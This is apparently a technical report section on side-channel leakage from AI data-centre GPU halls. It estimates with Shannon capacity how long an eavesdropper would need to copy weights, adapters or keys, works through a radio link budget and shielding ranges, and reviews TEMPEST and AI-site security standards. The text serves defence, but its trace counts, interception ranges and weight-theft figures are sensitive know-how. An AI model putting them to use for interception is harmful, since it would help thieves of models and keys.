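Activity and step timing can be picked up farther away along cables than by radio. Those signals have reached a utility's instruments, far beyond the few metres at which researchers have read GPUs by radio. For architectures, prompts and weights, the published evidence suggests that radio reaches farther, since the long-range recoveries all used antennas. It is uncertain which route carries keys farther, because a server that holds them may have an unfiltered copper line to the outside, and nobody appears to have published a test of such a line in a GPU hall. A site can test this itself by comparing the signals on each outgoing conductor when the server is idle and when it is repeatedly using a known test key.

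## How much signal it would take to copy the weights

Researchers have found signs of individual weights in a GPU's emissions, but a thief who wants to run a stolen model needs nearly all of them. Information theory limits how quickly anyone could collect the weights, however good their equipment and methods.

### An upper limit for any listener

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, calculated how much information a noisy channel can carry. For random noise spread evenly over the band, the formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* is

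C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain ratio, not in decibels. A sender who encodes a message well can approach this rate with hardly any errors, but nobody can reliably exceed it.

When the signal is far below the noise, the formula is close to

C ≈ 1.44 · B · S/N

Every 10 dB of extra loss then cuts the capacity to a tenth, so collecting the same secret takes ten times as long.

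An analyst can also solve the formula for the lowest ratio at which someone could receive K bits in T seconds:

SNR_min = 2^(K/(B·T)) − 1

In decibels, this is a lower limit on SNR_min in the range equation. An analyst who uses it should leave out the processing gain, because the formula already accounts for the whole recording time.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) stress in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* that a leaking chip is not a true communication channel, because nobody encodes the secret for the listener. They still use Shannon's channel capacity as an upper bound on what each trace can reveal, which gives a minimum number of traces for a successful attack.

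### A trillion weights

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. Suppose a listener receives a GPU's emission over a bandwidth of 100 MHz at a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB, meaning the signal has a thousandth of the noise power. The channel can then carry at most 100,000,000 · log₂(1.001), or about 144,000 bits per second, so copying the weights would take 1.8 years of perfect reception. At −40 dB, the level of one GPU among 10,000 equally strong ones, it would take about 18 years.

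The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies risks from AI, published a similar calculation in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper considers a government that has signed an agreement on AI and tries to smuggle data past the monitors in its own data centre. At 5,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years, and a model with a trillion such weights would take about 50 years.

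MIRI's scenario involves deliberate transmission, which can come much closer to Shannon's limit than a leak can. MIRI cites an experiment in which software used a computer's memory as a transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete. Nobody has shown a passive listener collecting weights at close to that rate.

### What loosens the limit

The 1.8-year minimum depends on the assumed bandwidth. If the emission is equally strong relative to the noise across 1 GHz, the capacity is ten times as high. Ten antennas with independent noise could add another factor of ten, cutting the minimum time to about six days. But extra bandwidth helps only if it contains extra signal. As MIRI notes, when the signal is far below the noise, capacity depends on the total signal power and the noise power per hertz, however the signal is spread across frequencies.

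The limit also applies to one GPU's signal at a time. In theory, a listener who could separate the signals from all 10,000 GPUs, each at −40 dB, would have 10,000 channels, enough to copy a trillion weights in about 15 hours. No known method can do this, but the possibility means that the capacity limit alone can't guarantee that the weights are safe.

Predictable noise protects less than the formula implies. Shannon showed that random noise with a flat spectrum limits a channel more than any other noise of the same average power. Some of the interference in a GPU hall is regular, and a listener who can predict that part can subtract it.

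The weights also contain less information than their file size suggests. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found that a weight in a common 16-bit format contains only about 11 to 12 bits of information, because some values are much more frequent than others. Even without touching the server, a passive listener could skip the predictable part of the signal, which would shorten the minimum time to copy the weights by more than a quarter.

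A thief could compress the weights far more by accepting some errors and repairing the damage with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training, it scored 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on a test of general knowledge. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 1.8 years would shrink to about three months.

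Brown and colleagues assume an intruder who has already broken into the server and compresses the weights there before sending them. A passive listener receives whatever the chip emits and can't compress the weights beforehand. The listener could settle for a rough copy and retrain it, but it's unknown whether retraining would repair the errors in an intercepted copy.

Where a company has adapted a public model, the part worth stealing is often an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that the smallest standard adapter for Llama3-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million weights. At 16 bits each, that is 48 million bits, which would take at least five and a half minutes to copy at −30 dB.

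Adapters can be smaller still. Morris and colleagues raised a public model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, less than a 256-bit key. The result holds for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Other training methods needed much larger updates. The result also doesn't apply to a leading developer's own model, because a thief can't download its base weights.

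### Why real recovery would be much slower

The capacity formula counts all the signal power as useful, but most of what a GPU emits doesn't depend on the values of the weights. It comes from steady carriers and from the pattern of memory traffic, which would be almost the same for any model with that architecture. If, for illustration, only a thousandth of the received power depended on the weights, the estimate would rise from 1.8 years to 1,800.

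Even that part of the signal is useful only to a listener who knows the inputs to each layer. The listener would therefore have to recover the model layer by layer, and early mistakes would spoil the later results.

A trillion-weight model also runs across many GPUs. If 16 GPUs each hold a sixteenth of it, a listener who follows one of them perfectly gets only that sixteenth. During a 100-day training run, a listener at −30 dB could receive at most 1.2 trillion bits, about 16% of the total, and much of this would describe values that later steps had replaced.

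Experiments on single weights are still far from the limit. *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind *Kraken*, extracted weights from small embedded GPUs with a probe at the chip. An 8-bit weight took about 300,000 traces on average, and 16-bit weights took up to 20 million. When the GPU processed 16 inputs at once instead of one, 500,000 traces were enough for an 8-bit weight. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the recording at around 15 million traces over 10 days, or about 17 a second. Horvath and colleagues, also measuring at the chip, later reduced the average to about 100,000 traces per weight.

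The number of traces doesn't have to grow with the size of the model, because each trace contains evidence about many weights. *BarraCUDA* needed only one set of traces, recorded with random known inputs, to attack one weight after another. Multiplying 100,000 traces by a trillion weights would therefore exaggerate the difficulty.

The computation grows with the number of weights. Horvath and colleagues say that copying a full model remains hard in large part because of the computing needed to work out every weight. They allow 2^44 combinations for each weight, and checking these against 4,000 averaged recordings, the number they used at 1 m, takes at least 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per weight. For a trillion weights, a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 5 million years, and 10,000 such GPUs would need more than 500 years. An adapter with 3 million weights would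 take one GPU about 17 years, or 17 GPUs about one year.

A better search method could shorten these times, but 4,000 averaged recordings clearly identified only one weight in three. The adapter estimate also assumes that the attacker can control or know the inputs, and how to do this is the main unsolved problem. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a public model should not rely on the large number of weights for protection.

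### Small secrets

The table gives the minimum time to receive each secret over 100 MHz of bandwidth. The time for the architecture is based on three pages of text at 24,000 bits per page.

| Secret | Size in bits | Minimum time at −30 dB | Minimum time at −40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights: a trillion, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Adapter: 3 million weights, 16 bits each | 48 million | 5.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
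| Architecture | 72,000 | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Cryptographic key | 256 | 2 milliseconds | 18 milliseconds |
| Whether the hall is busy | 1 | Under 0.01 milliseconds | Under 0.1 milliseconds |

These are lower limits, not predictions. They rule out a quick theft of all the weights through a channel this weak, but do almost nothing to rule out the theft of a key. With a year of recording, the minimum signal-to-noise ratio is about −28 dB for the weights and below −130 dB for the key. No real listener could work at −130 dB, because clocks drift and interference changes. A key is too small for its size to protect it, so its protection has to come from the way the chip leaks.

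In practice, recovering a key takes far more than 2 milliseconds of signal. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, lists attacks that recovered AES keys with between about 10 traces, on a simple microcontroller, and 1.5 million, on an Intel processor with built-in encryption circuits. Recovering a single weight has taken between about 10,000 and 20 million traces, and yields only a trillionth of the secret, whereas a key is the whole secret. The inputs are also easier to obtain when attacking a key, because an attacker can often see the encrypted messages it has produced.

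AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a server that encrypts 1 GB a second uses its key about 60 million times a second, which gives a listener plenty of repetition. By the formula that Cheng and colleagues use, a trace at −40 dB reveals at most 0.00007 bits, so recovering each 8-bit piece of a key takes at least 110,000 traces. A key that the server replaces before a listener has collected that many should be hard to recover in full.

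Capacity alone is not a sufficient safety limit for keys, however. It measures how much someone can learn reliably, and *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that it can understate how much a leak improves a guess. If a fault exposes a whole 256-bit key one time in a hundred, a listener gains fewer than 3 bits on average but has a 1% chance of getting the key. This matters less for the weights, because a single fault is unlikely to expose a terabyte.

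Even a small secret can't always be intercepted from far away. *Deep-Learning-Based Radio-Frequency Side-Channel Attack on Quantum Key Distribution* (2023) tested a device that sends keys encoded in light. The researchers could not recover the key from more than a few centimetres away, but at about 2.5 m they could still tell whether the device was sending a key or idle. The key was random, so they probably had no repetitions to average. Keys can leak farther, as with the server in Kuhn's example, whose secret parameters others recovered from 5 m away.

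On this evidence, activity can probably be recovered from the greatest distance, followed by architecture and keys, and the full weights only from much closer. Of the smaller secrets, keys matter most to a site's defences because of what they unlock. A limit on the leak rate that protects the weights may not protect the keys at all. MIRI calculates that keeping a 1 GHz band below 1,000 bits per second requires a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB. At that rate, copying a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but copying a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second.

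### When a stolen key exposes the weights

The key to an encrypted copy of the weights is far smaller than the weights, so recovering it takes much less signal. But a thief also needs the encrypted copy, which is about as large as the weights. Someone therefore still has to get about a terabyte out of the site or record it in transit.

Some developers try to make copying the weights difficult by limiting how much data can leave. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes controls on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, so that the size of the weights makes them harder to steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method. This limit applies whether or not the weights are encrypted.

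The argument works only if the limit covers every way data can leave. Backups, discarded drives and links that copy models between sites can all give an outsider a complete encrypted file. Emissions also bypass a network limit. At −30 dB over 100 MHz, the capacity formula gives a maximum of 1.6 GB a day, which is not negligible compared with a limit of 10 GB.

How much a stolen key exposes depends on what the key is for. A key that protects one connection for an hour exposes only that hour's traffic, although a fast link can carry a whole model in that time. A long-lived key for stored files could expose every copy made under it, including one that a thief took years earlier. A login key could let an intruder reach the weights directly, but the limits on outgoing data would still apply.

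If an outsider could plausibly get an encrypted copy of the weights, a site should therefore use the key's recovery range as their recovery range. If every encrypted copy stays inside the site, the weights' own range applies, which is probably much shorter.

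## A worked estimate for one hall and the controlled distance it implies

Suppose a hall holds 10,000 separately certified units, each emitting a steady 500 MHz tone at the maximum strength the interference rules allow. Real units are probably quieter, but nobody has published how strongly they emit, so the legal limit is the safest starting point. The ranges below are therefore upper bounds on how far away a listener with the stated antenna and receiver could pick up emissions from compliant equipment, not predictions of what someone would pick up outside a real hall.

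### The budget

At this frequency, the Class A limit is 47 dBµV/m at 10 m, measured in a 120 kHz bandwidth. *EN 55032 / CISPR 32 Class A RE Limits*, an unofficial online table, lists 57 dBµV/m for the same equipment tested at 3 m. The 10 dB difference is close to the 10.5 dB that the free-space law predicts.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emission at 10 m | 47 dBµV/m | Class A limit |
| Antenna gain | 16 dB | Kuhn's estimate for an antenna that fits behind a window |
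| Building loss | 20 dB | Between the ITU's medians for its two types of building |
| Radio noise | 9 dBµV/m | Thermal noise at 500 MHz in the same 120 kHz |
| Receiver noise | 5 dB | A better receiver than the 10 dB that Kuhn assumed |
| Required signal-to-noise ratio | 0 dB | Signal as strong as the noise |

The margin is 47 + 16 − 20 − 9 − 5 − 0 = 29 dB. In free space, the range equation gives 10 × 10^(29/20), or about 280 m. If power falls with the fourth power of distance, the range is 10 × 10^(29/40), or about 53 m. The next table adds three other cases.

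| What the listener receives | Margin | Range in free space | Range with fourth-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's carrier | 29 dB | 280 m | 53 m |
| One unit's sidebands | 4 dB | 16 m | 13 m |
| All 10,000 carriers | 69 dB | 28 km | 530 m |
| All sidebands, with the units working in step | 44 dB | 1.6 km | 130 m |

The sidebands are 25 dB weaker than the carrier, in the middle of the range that Zajic and colleagues measured. The 16 m is the maximum distance for detecting the sidebands. If extracting information from them required a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, that distance would shrink to 5 m.

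The rows for the whole hall include the 40 dB that 10,000 units add if all their tones fall within the same 120 kHz. Clocks accurate to 25 parts per million would meet that condition, because they would spread the tones over only 25 kHz. But the limit applies to each product as tested. If a manufacturer certifies servers with eight accelerators each, 10,000 accelerators make up only 1,250 units, and the free-space range drops from 28 km to 10 km. Both ranges assume a clear path. With the source 2 m above flat ground, a receiver 28 km away would have to be about 30 m up to be above the horizon. Detecting the carriers alone would reveal only that the hall was running.

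The last row matters more, because it describes a training run, whose shared rhythm is in the sidebands.

The fourth-power column can underestimate the range, so the two columns are not a best and a worst case for every site. It applies the steep loss from 10 m outward, but near the ground that loss begins only at the breakpoint, which is 27 m away at 500 MHz when the source and the antenna are both 2 m up. Using free-space loss up to the breakpoint and fourth-power loss beyond it gives a range of 87 m for one unit's carrier, compared with 53 m in the column. If the eavesdropper is at a window 10 m up, the breakpoint moves out to 133 m and the range grows to about 190 m. A site that relied on the 53 m figure could put its fence too close to the hall.

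Shielding greatly reduces the interception range. The next table gives free-space ranges with a shielded room inside the building. The room's attenuation adds to the 20 dB from the walls.

| Shielding | One unit's carrier | All carriers | All sidebands in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 m | 28 km | 1.6 km |
| 50 dB | 90 cm | 89 m | 5 m |
| 80 dB | 3 cm | 2.8 m | 16 cm |
| 100 dB | Under 1 cm | 28 cm | 2 cm |

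With 80 dB of shielding, every range is shorter than the hall. The formula isn't accurate at such short distances, but it does show that no signal could be received outside the building. This holds only while the shield is intact. In the earlier example of a shielded hall, an open door reduced the average attenuation to 30 dB, which here would make the carriers detectable up to 890 m away and the shared sidebands up to 50 m. If the shield forms the outer wall of the hall, the building's 20 dB must be left out of the calculation to avoid counting the same wall twice. The carriers' range with 80 dB would then be 28 m.

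### The inputs that matter most

The estimate depends most on its least certain inputs, chiefly source strength. One unit's carrier is detectable from 28 m if the units emit 20 dB below the limit, and from 2.8 m if they emit 40 dB below it. Such gaps are plausible, since the displays that Kuhn read emitted at least 33 dB below the Class B limits.

Xiao and colleagues reported a range of 6 m for recovering architectures from signals between 5 and 6 GHz, which offers a rough check. At those frequencies, the Class B limit is 74 dBµV/m at 3 m, and thermal noise in a 1 MHz band is about 39 dBµV/m. With an assumed antenna gain of 10 dB and receiver noise of 5 dB, a tone at the limit would be detectable from about 290 m. The real attack stopped working at about a fiftieth of that distance, a difference of 34 dB. Evidently the useful signal was far below the limit, the attack needed a signal-to-noise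 ratio well above 0 dB, or both. Replacing the budget's 25 dB for sidebands with 34 dB would reduce the 16 m estimate to less than 6 m.

Building loss is the next largest uncertainty. The tenth of traditional buildings with the lowest loss block only about 6 dB, which would extend the 280 m distance to 1.4 km. A thermally efficient building with the median loss of 31 dB would shorten it to 79 m. The assumed 20 dB may be reasonable for a metal-clad hall, but it is too high for an older brick building.

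The remaining physical terms matter less. The noise in the budget is already close to the lowest an antenna pointed at a building can receive, so any additional noise would only shorten the range. A perfect receiver would remove 5 dB and nearly double the range. An antenna with 10 dB more gain, which might fit in a rented building, would roughly triple it.

The largest gap in the budget is that it sets an upper bound on the equipment's contribution but not on what an eavesdropper can gain by processing the signal. It assumes a 120 kHz receiver bandwidth because test laboratories use one, but a pattern that changes a few hundred times a second fits into 1 kHz. The narrower band lets in 21 dB less noise, which extends the range of one unit's sidebands from 16 m to about 170 m. An eavesdropper who gained another 20 dB by aligning 100 passes of the same computation could in theory work from 1.7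 km, if the emission were at the legal limit and no other machine interfered.

### From single values to distributions

A single number for each input hides how uncertain the result is. When several independent uncertainties add up in decibels, the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the units emit 20 dB below the limit on average, with a standard deviation of 10 dB. Let the standard deviations be 8 dB for building loss, 3 dB for antenna gain and 2 dB for receiver noise. These values are illustrative, although the one for buildings is close to the spread in the ITU's model for traditional ones. The margin for one unit's carrier then has a mean of 9 dB and a standard deviation of

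√(10² + 8² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 13 dB

The median range in free space is 28 m. The range is longer than about 350 m in 5% of cases and shorter than about 2 m in another 5%. Source strength accounts for 56% of the variance and building loss for 36%, so a site gains little by refining the other two inputs.

This method also avoids compounding pessimistic assumptions. If an analyst set each of the four inputs so that the true value would favour the eavesdropper more only one time in 20, and then added them up, the range would be 2.2 km. All four are very unlikely to be that bad at once, so a site that planned for 2.2 km would buy far more land or shielding than a one-in-20 risk requires.

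But an eavesdropper can look for the side of the building that blocks the least, so the calculation shouldn't treat building loss as purely random. Fixing it at its 10th percentile, about 10 dB, raises the median range to 92 m and the one-in-20 range to about 690 m. Kuhn made a similar distinction between chance and the eavesdropper's choices, and wanted the figures for the eavesdropper's antenna and signal processing to come from practical demonstrations. For those terms, calculating separate cases, such as a van for an afternoon and a rented building for a year, is clearer than assigning probabilities to what an intelligence service might do.

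The inputs may also depend on one another. If one server has a badly fitted panel because of a design fault, thousands of identical servers probably have it too. Averaging over many machines reduces the effect of random differences between them, but not the effect of an error they all share.

### Replacing assumptions with measurements

A site can narrow its two largest uncertainties by measuring its racks' emissions at close range and the signal loss through its own walls. Suppose the racks emit 25 dBµV/m at 10 m and the building attenuates the signal by at least 28 dB in every accessible direction. The margin for one unit's carrier then drops from 29 dB to −1 dB, and the range drops to 9 m. If each measurement is accurate to 3 dB, the standard deviation falls below 6 dB and the one-in-20 range is about 26 m, compared with 350 m under the distributions assumed above. A few days of measurement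 could therefore greatly reduce the land the site needs to control.

The two measurements should be separate, because a single measurement at the fence can't show why a signal is weak. If the receiver there detects nothing, the equipment might be quiet, the building might shield it well, or the receiver might be insensitive. Knowing each term also lets the operator predict what will change if they replace the racks or cut a new opening in the wall.

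The site's own testers have an advantage over an eavesdropper because they control the workload. Kuhn points out that an ordinary spectrum analyser can miss signals that an eavesdropper could recover by averaging, and he proposes testing at 1 m to compensate. A tester who can synchronise with the equipment can also average known repetitions. In Kuhn's display example, averaging 1,024 frames gives a gain of 30 dB.

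The US Air Force has used both kinds of measurement. Its manual *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), approved for public release, describes zone testing, which rates the building for its attenuation and the equipment for how far its compromising emanations reach. Facility testing instead checks whether compromising emanations from the working facility as a whole can be detected outside the area it controls. The manual calls facility testing one of the best methods but a costly one. In zone testing, rating a building took a team of three a day or a day and a half, plus travel, and rating a personal computer took one to two days. Test results take precedence over all the manual's other guidance.

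A facility test is valid only until the equipment or its arrangement changes. This condition is hard to meet in an AI hall, where operators replace accelerators every few years and constantly move failed servers. Replacing a server with another of the same model should matter little, but a new generation of racks calls for a new test. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, likewise says that the amount of shielding for a facility should be based on a survey and an analysis that uses predicted or measured power levels.

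### Choosing the controlled distance

The controlled distance has to exceed the recovery range of every secret the site wants to protect by distance. Carrier detection is the wrong standard for most sites because, assuming free-space propagation, preventing it would require 28 km of empty land, and satellites could still photograph the hall.

This estimate places the hypothetical hall's fence 100 m from the nearest racks. The free-space bound for the hall's shared sidebands during training is 1.6 km, so the hall needs at least 24 dB of shielding to bring that distance within the fence. An eavesdropper with a narrower band or many aligned training steps could intercept the sidebands from farther away, and the shield will lose some of its effect over time. Allowing 20 dB for both would raise the requirement to about 45 dB. The 20 dB is a judgement, since nobody has tested how much of an architecture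 can be recovered from a hall's combined signal.

Copying the weights should be far harder at that distance. With the same antenna, the 2 million traces that Horvath and colleagues used at 1 m would become 20 billion at 100 m, and a building loss of 20 dB would raise this to 2 trillion. At 1,000 traces a second, recording them would take more than 60 years. A better antenna would shorten this, but other machines would still interfere with the signal, and the eavesdropper still wouldn't know the inputs.

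The budget can't give a useful single range for cryptographic keys, because how much of a server's emission depends on the key is unknown. If that part is 60 dB weaker than the carrier and an eavesdropper aligns 100,000 repetitions, the range is 89 m in free space. The range grows to 890 m if the key-dependent signal is 20 dB stronger, and falls to 9 m if it is 20 dB weaker. A site that can't measure the signal would be wise to shield the few servers that hold its most important keys instead of relying on the fence.

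The distance should run from the nearest equipment, not the middle of the hall, to the nearest point where an outsider could stay undisturbed. That point may be above or below the hall if other tenants share the building. The budget covers only radio waves, so each cable and pipe that crosses the boundary needs its own estimate.

### Trading distance for shielding

In free space, 20 dB of shielding reduces the range to a tenth, and the area within range of a small source to a hundredth. If a small source needs a controlled distance of 500 m without the shielding, it needs 50 m with it, and the controlled area falls from 79 hectares to 0.8 hectares.

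Shielding saves a smaller proportion of the land around a large hall, because the hall itself takes up space. A hall 100 m square needs about 100 hectares with a 500 m strip around it and about 4 hectares with a 50 m strip, so the area falls by a factor of 26 rather than 100. Where power falls with the fourth power of distance, the same 20 dB of shielding reduces the required distance only 3.2-fold. Shielding therefore saves the most land where there is a clear line of sight, because power falls more slowly with distance there.

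Adding shielding later is expensive because the shield has to surround the equipment. *MIL-HDBK-232A* notes that most shields for whole facilities are six-sided. In a working hall, the racks already stand where the shielded floor has to go, and the power cables, network cables and coolant pipes already cross the walls. Builders would have to treat every crossing and probably move the racks. Adamo's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* gives examples from ordinary secure rooms, such as removing a layer of drywall to add metal foil, or fitting waveguides (metal tubes that admit air but block radio waves) to existing openings. Adamo sells this kind of advice, but its point that late changes are expensive is hard to dispute.

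Lost computing time may cost more than the building work. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $480,000 a day, or about $43 million over three months. An operator who isn't sure a shield is needed could make it much easier to complete one later by putting a conductive layer under the floor, routing cables and pipes through a few planned entry points, and leaving space for filters.

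### How Air Force reviewers weighed distance

The Air Force manual shows how an organisation can combine distance with other factors to keep compromising emanations within the inspectable space at the least possible cost. Reviewers consider where a site is, how much secret information it processes, how sensitive that information is and how long it stays valuable. They also consider who controls access to the area and what is known about the equipment. The longer a secret stays valuable, the more caution it calls for. By that standard, a model's weights would rank below a key that protects years of backups if a newer model replaces the weights within months.

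Reviewers draw the inspectable space on a map. Following the manual, they imagine managing a spy with several years of experience and expensive equipment, and consider how much risk they would take with that person. According to the manual, eavesdropping from inside a military base is extremely unlikely, and reviewers may also include in the space exposed places outside the fence where a spy would fear discovery. On foreign bases, an area counts only if American staff can enter it with less than an hour's notice.

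An AI company should apply this reasoning with care, because a data centre may lack the armed guards and legal power to search vehicles that a base has. A spy in a van parked outside a commercial site might risk only being asked to leave.

The manual then sorts both space and equipment into zones. Space of less than 20 m is Zone A, 20 to 100 m is Zone B, and more than 100 m is Zone C. Equipment belongs to the zone that matches how far its compromising emanations reach. If that distance is unknown, the reviewer assumes 20 to 100 m. Placing such equipment at a site with less than 100 m of inspectable space may create serious hazards, and a certified specialist then has to evaluate it. For a GPU hall without test results, the default distance would be 100 m. These rules were written for the equipment of 2001, mostly single machines in offices, and don't address thousands of accelerators working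 in step.

Building materials can substitute for some of the distance. The zones are 16 dB apart, and a poured concrete floor on a steel pan attenuates emissions by about 20 dB, which raises the inspectable space by one zone in that direction. An 8-inch (20 cm) reinforced concrete wall provides 12 dB, or three-quarters of a zone, and a brick wall 4 dB, or a quarter. These values are rough. The manual lists 20 dB for 6 inches of reinforced concrete, more than for the thicker wall. Free-space loss is 14 dB from 20 to 100 m, close to the stated 16 dB, but 26 dB from 1 to 20 m.

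The Air Force standard for shielded rooms was 50 dB, plus 10 dB to allow for ageing, with at least 1 m of controlled space around the room, or 3 m where the threat was high. The worked budget gives a similar distance for a single machine, whose carrier has a range of 90 cm behind 50 dB of shielding. For 10,000 units in step, the sidebands reach 5 m and the carriers 89 m. A large hall may therefore need more shielding than the Air Force required, more space around it, or both. The manual also requires an annual inspection for rust, cracks, loose bolts and similar faults, and a new attenuation test every three years.

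### Current requirements for AI sites

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most specific proposal for AI sites. It comes from a non-profit task force of AI developers, data-centre operators and security experts, and describes what a site would need to withstand the most capable states. SL5 is the highest of RAND's security levels. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that developers can't add at short notice. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

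The draft requires radio-frequency shielding around every area that processes protected information, and dedicated power conditioning to prevent analysis of the power line. It bans wireless devices in these areas, and it bans windows except where safety codes require them. Machines with direct access to the most important models must also be in shielded racks that meet the NSA specification that calls for 100 dB. Since these include the machines that train and run the models, the rule could cover most of a developer's accelerators.

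Thiergart and colleagues leave the quantities most relevant to a range estimate open. These are the TEMPEST zone for these areas and the attenuation of the racks, including whether a reduced specification would be enough. The worked budget suggests that racks with 60 dB of attenuation would limit detection of one unit's carrier to 28 cm and of the shared sidebands to 1.6 m, but that the combined carriers would still be detectable from 28 m. That attenuation may be enough to protect the contents of the machines if the estimate of the source is right and the shielding lasts, but hiding the fact that they are running would take more.

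Compliance would also be hard to check. The draft refers to an NSA memorandum on laboratory tests for compromising emanations, but Kuhn wrote in 2005 that freedom-of-information requests had produced only excerpts of such standards, without the emission limits. Unless the government has since shared those limits, a private company can't tell whether its equipment meets them. The draft also lets a company's own security chief approve the site, and raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance.

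For the building, the draft relies on part of ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. How much of it applies depends on whether the developer wants to protect only weights and keys or also its algorithms, including model architecture. According to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a certified TEMPEST specialist gives direction on shielding based on the risk at each facility, so the directive alone doesn't determine how much shielding every room needs.

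These rules change over time. In 2012, officials removed the term "inspectable space" from the TEMPEST checklist in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, which contains the detailed construction rules. The Defense Department's checklist of December 2025 still uses the term. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) reports that the directive is being modernised. A developer that starts building now should record the attenuation and distances it designs for, as well as the version of the rules it follows.

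*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, does not cover emanations. It discusses side channels only in connection with shared hardware and the controllers that manage servers remotely. The draft is limited to the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a separate effort, so it gives an operator no guidance on where to put the fence. It does recommend designing security in from the start to lower the cost of fixing problems later, and this applies to shielding as well.

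### Distance, shielding or accepted risk

Distance needs little maintenance and protects against all radio emissions, including those that nobody has thought to measure. But extra protection takes a lot of land, and a neighbour can build a tower that overlooks the fence. Distance suits a rural campus that has to own the land anyway for power equipment and future halls.

Shielding attenuates the signal far more than extra land can, and may be the only option for a hall in a city. But one worn door seal or badly installed cable can undo much of that attenuation, so the operator has to pay for inspections and repairs as long as the hall runs. The Air Force manual advises against shielding when it costs more than the alternatives, and counts maintenance as part of that cost. It also puts the price of TEMPEST-certified equipment at two to five times that of ordinary equipment. If that ratio held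 for accelerators, which usually make up most of a hall's cost, shielding the room or the racks would be cheaper.

Under the Air Force manual, local staff could not accept more risk than national officials had already accepted when they set the minimum requirements. A private developer has no such baseline and has to decide which losses it could bear. It can reasonably accept that outsiders will know when the hall is busy, since the utility can see this too. Accepting the possible loss of an architecture is harder to justify while no one has tested how far from a full hall it can be recovered, but a developer whose designs are mostly public might still do so.

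Accepting the risk is hardest to justify for a long-lived key that protects copies of the weights outside the site. Such keys may be in only a few machines, which can go into a small shielded room at a fraction of the cost of shielding the hall. For the hypothetical hall with its 100 m fence, a sensible plan would be to give that room the full 100 dB of shielding and measure emissions from the first racks before filling the hall. The operator could then shield the rest of the hall if the measured signal from a training run, scaled up to 10,000 units, would reach past the fence.
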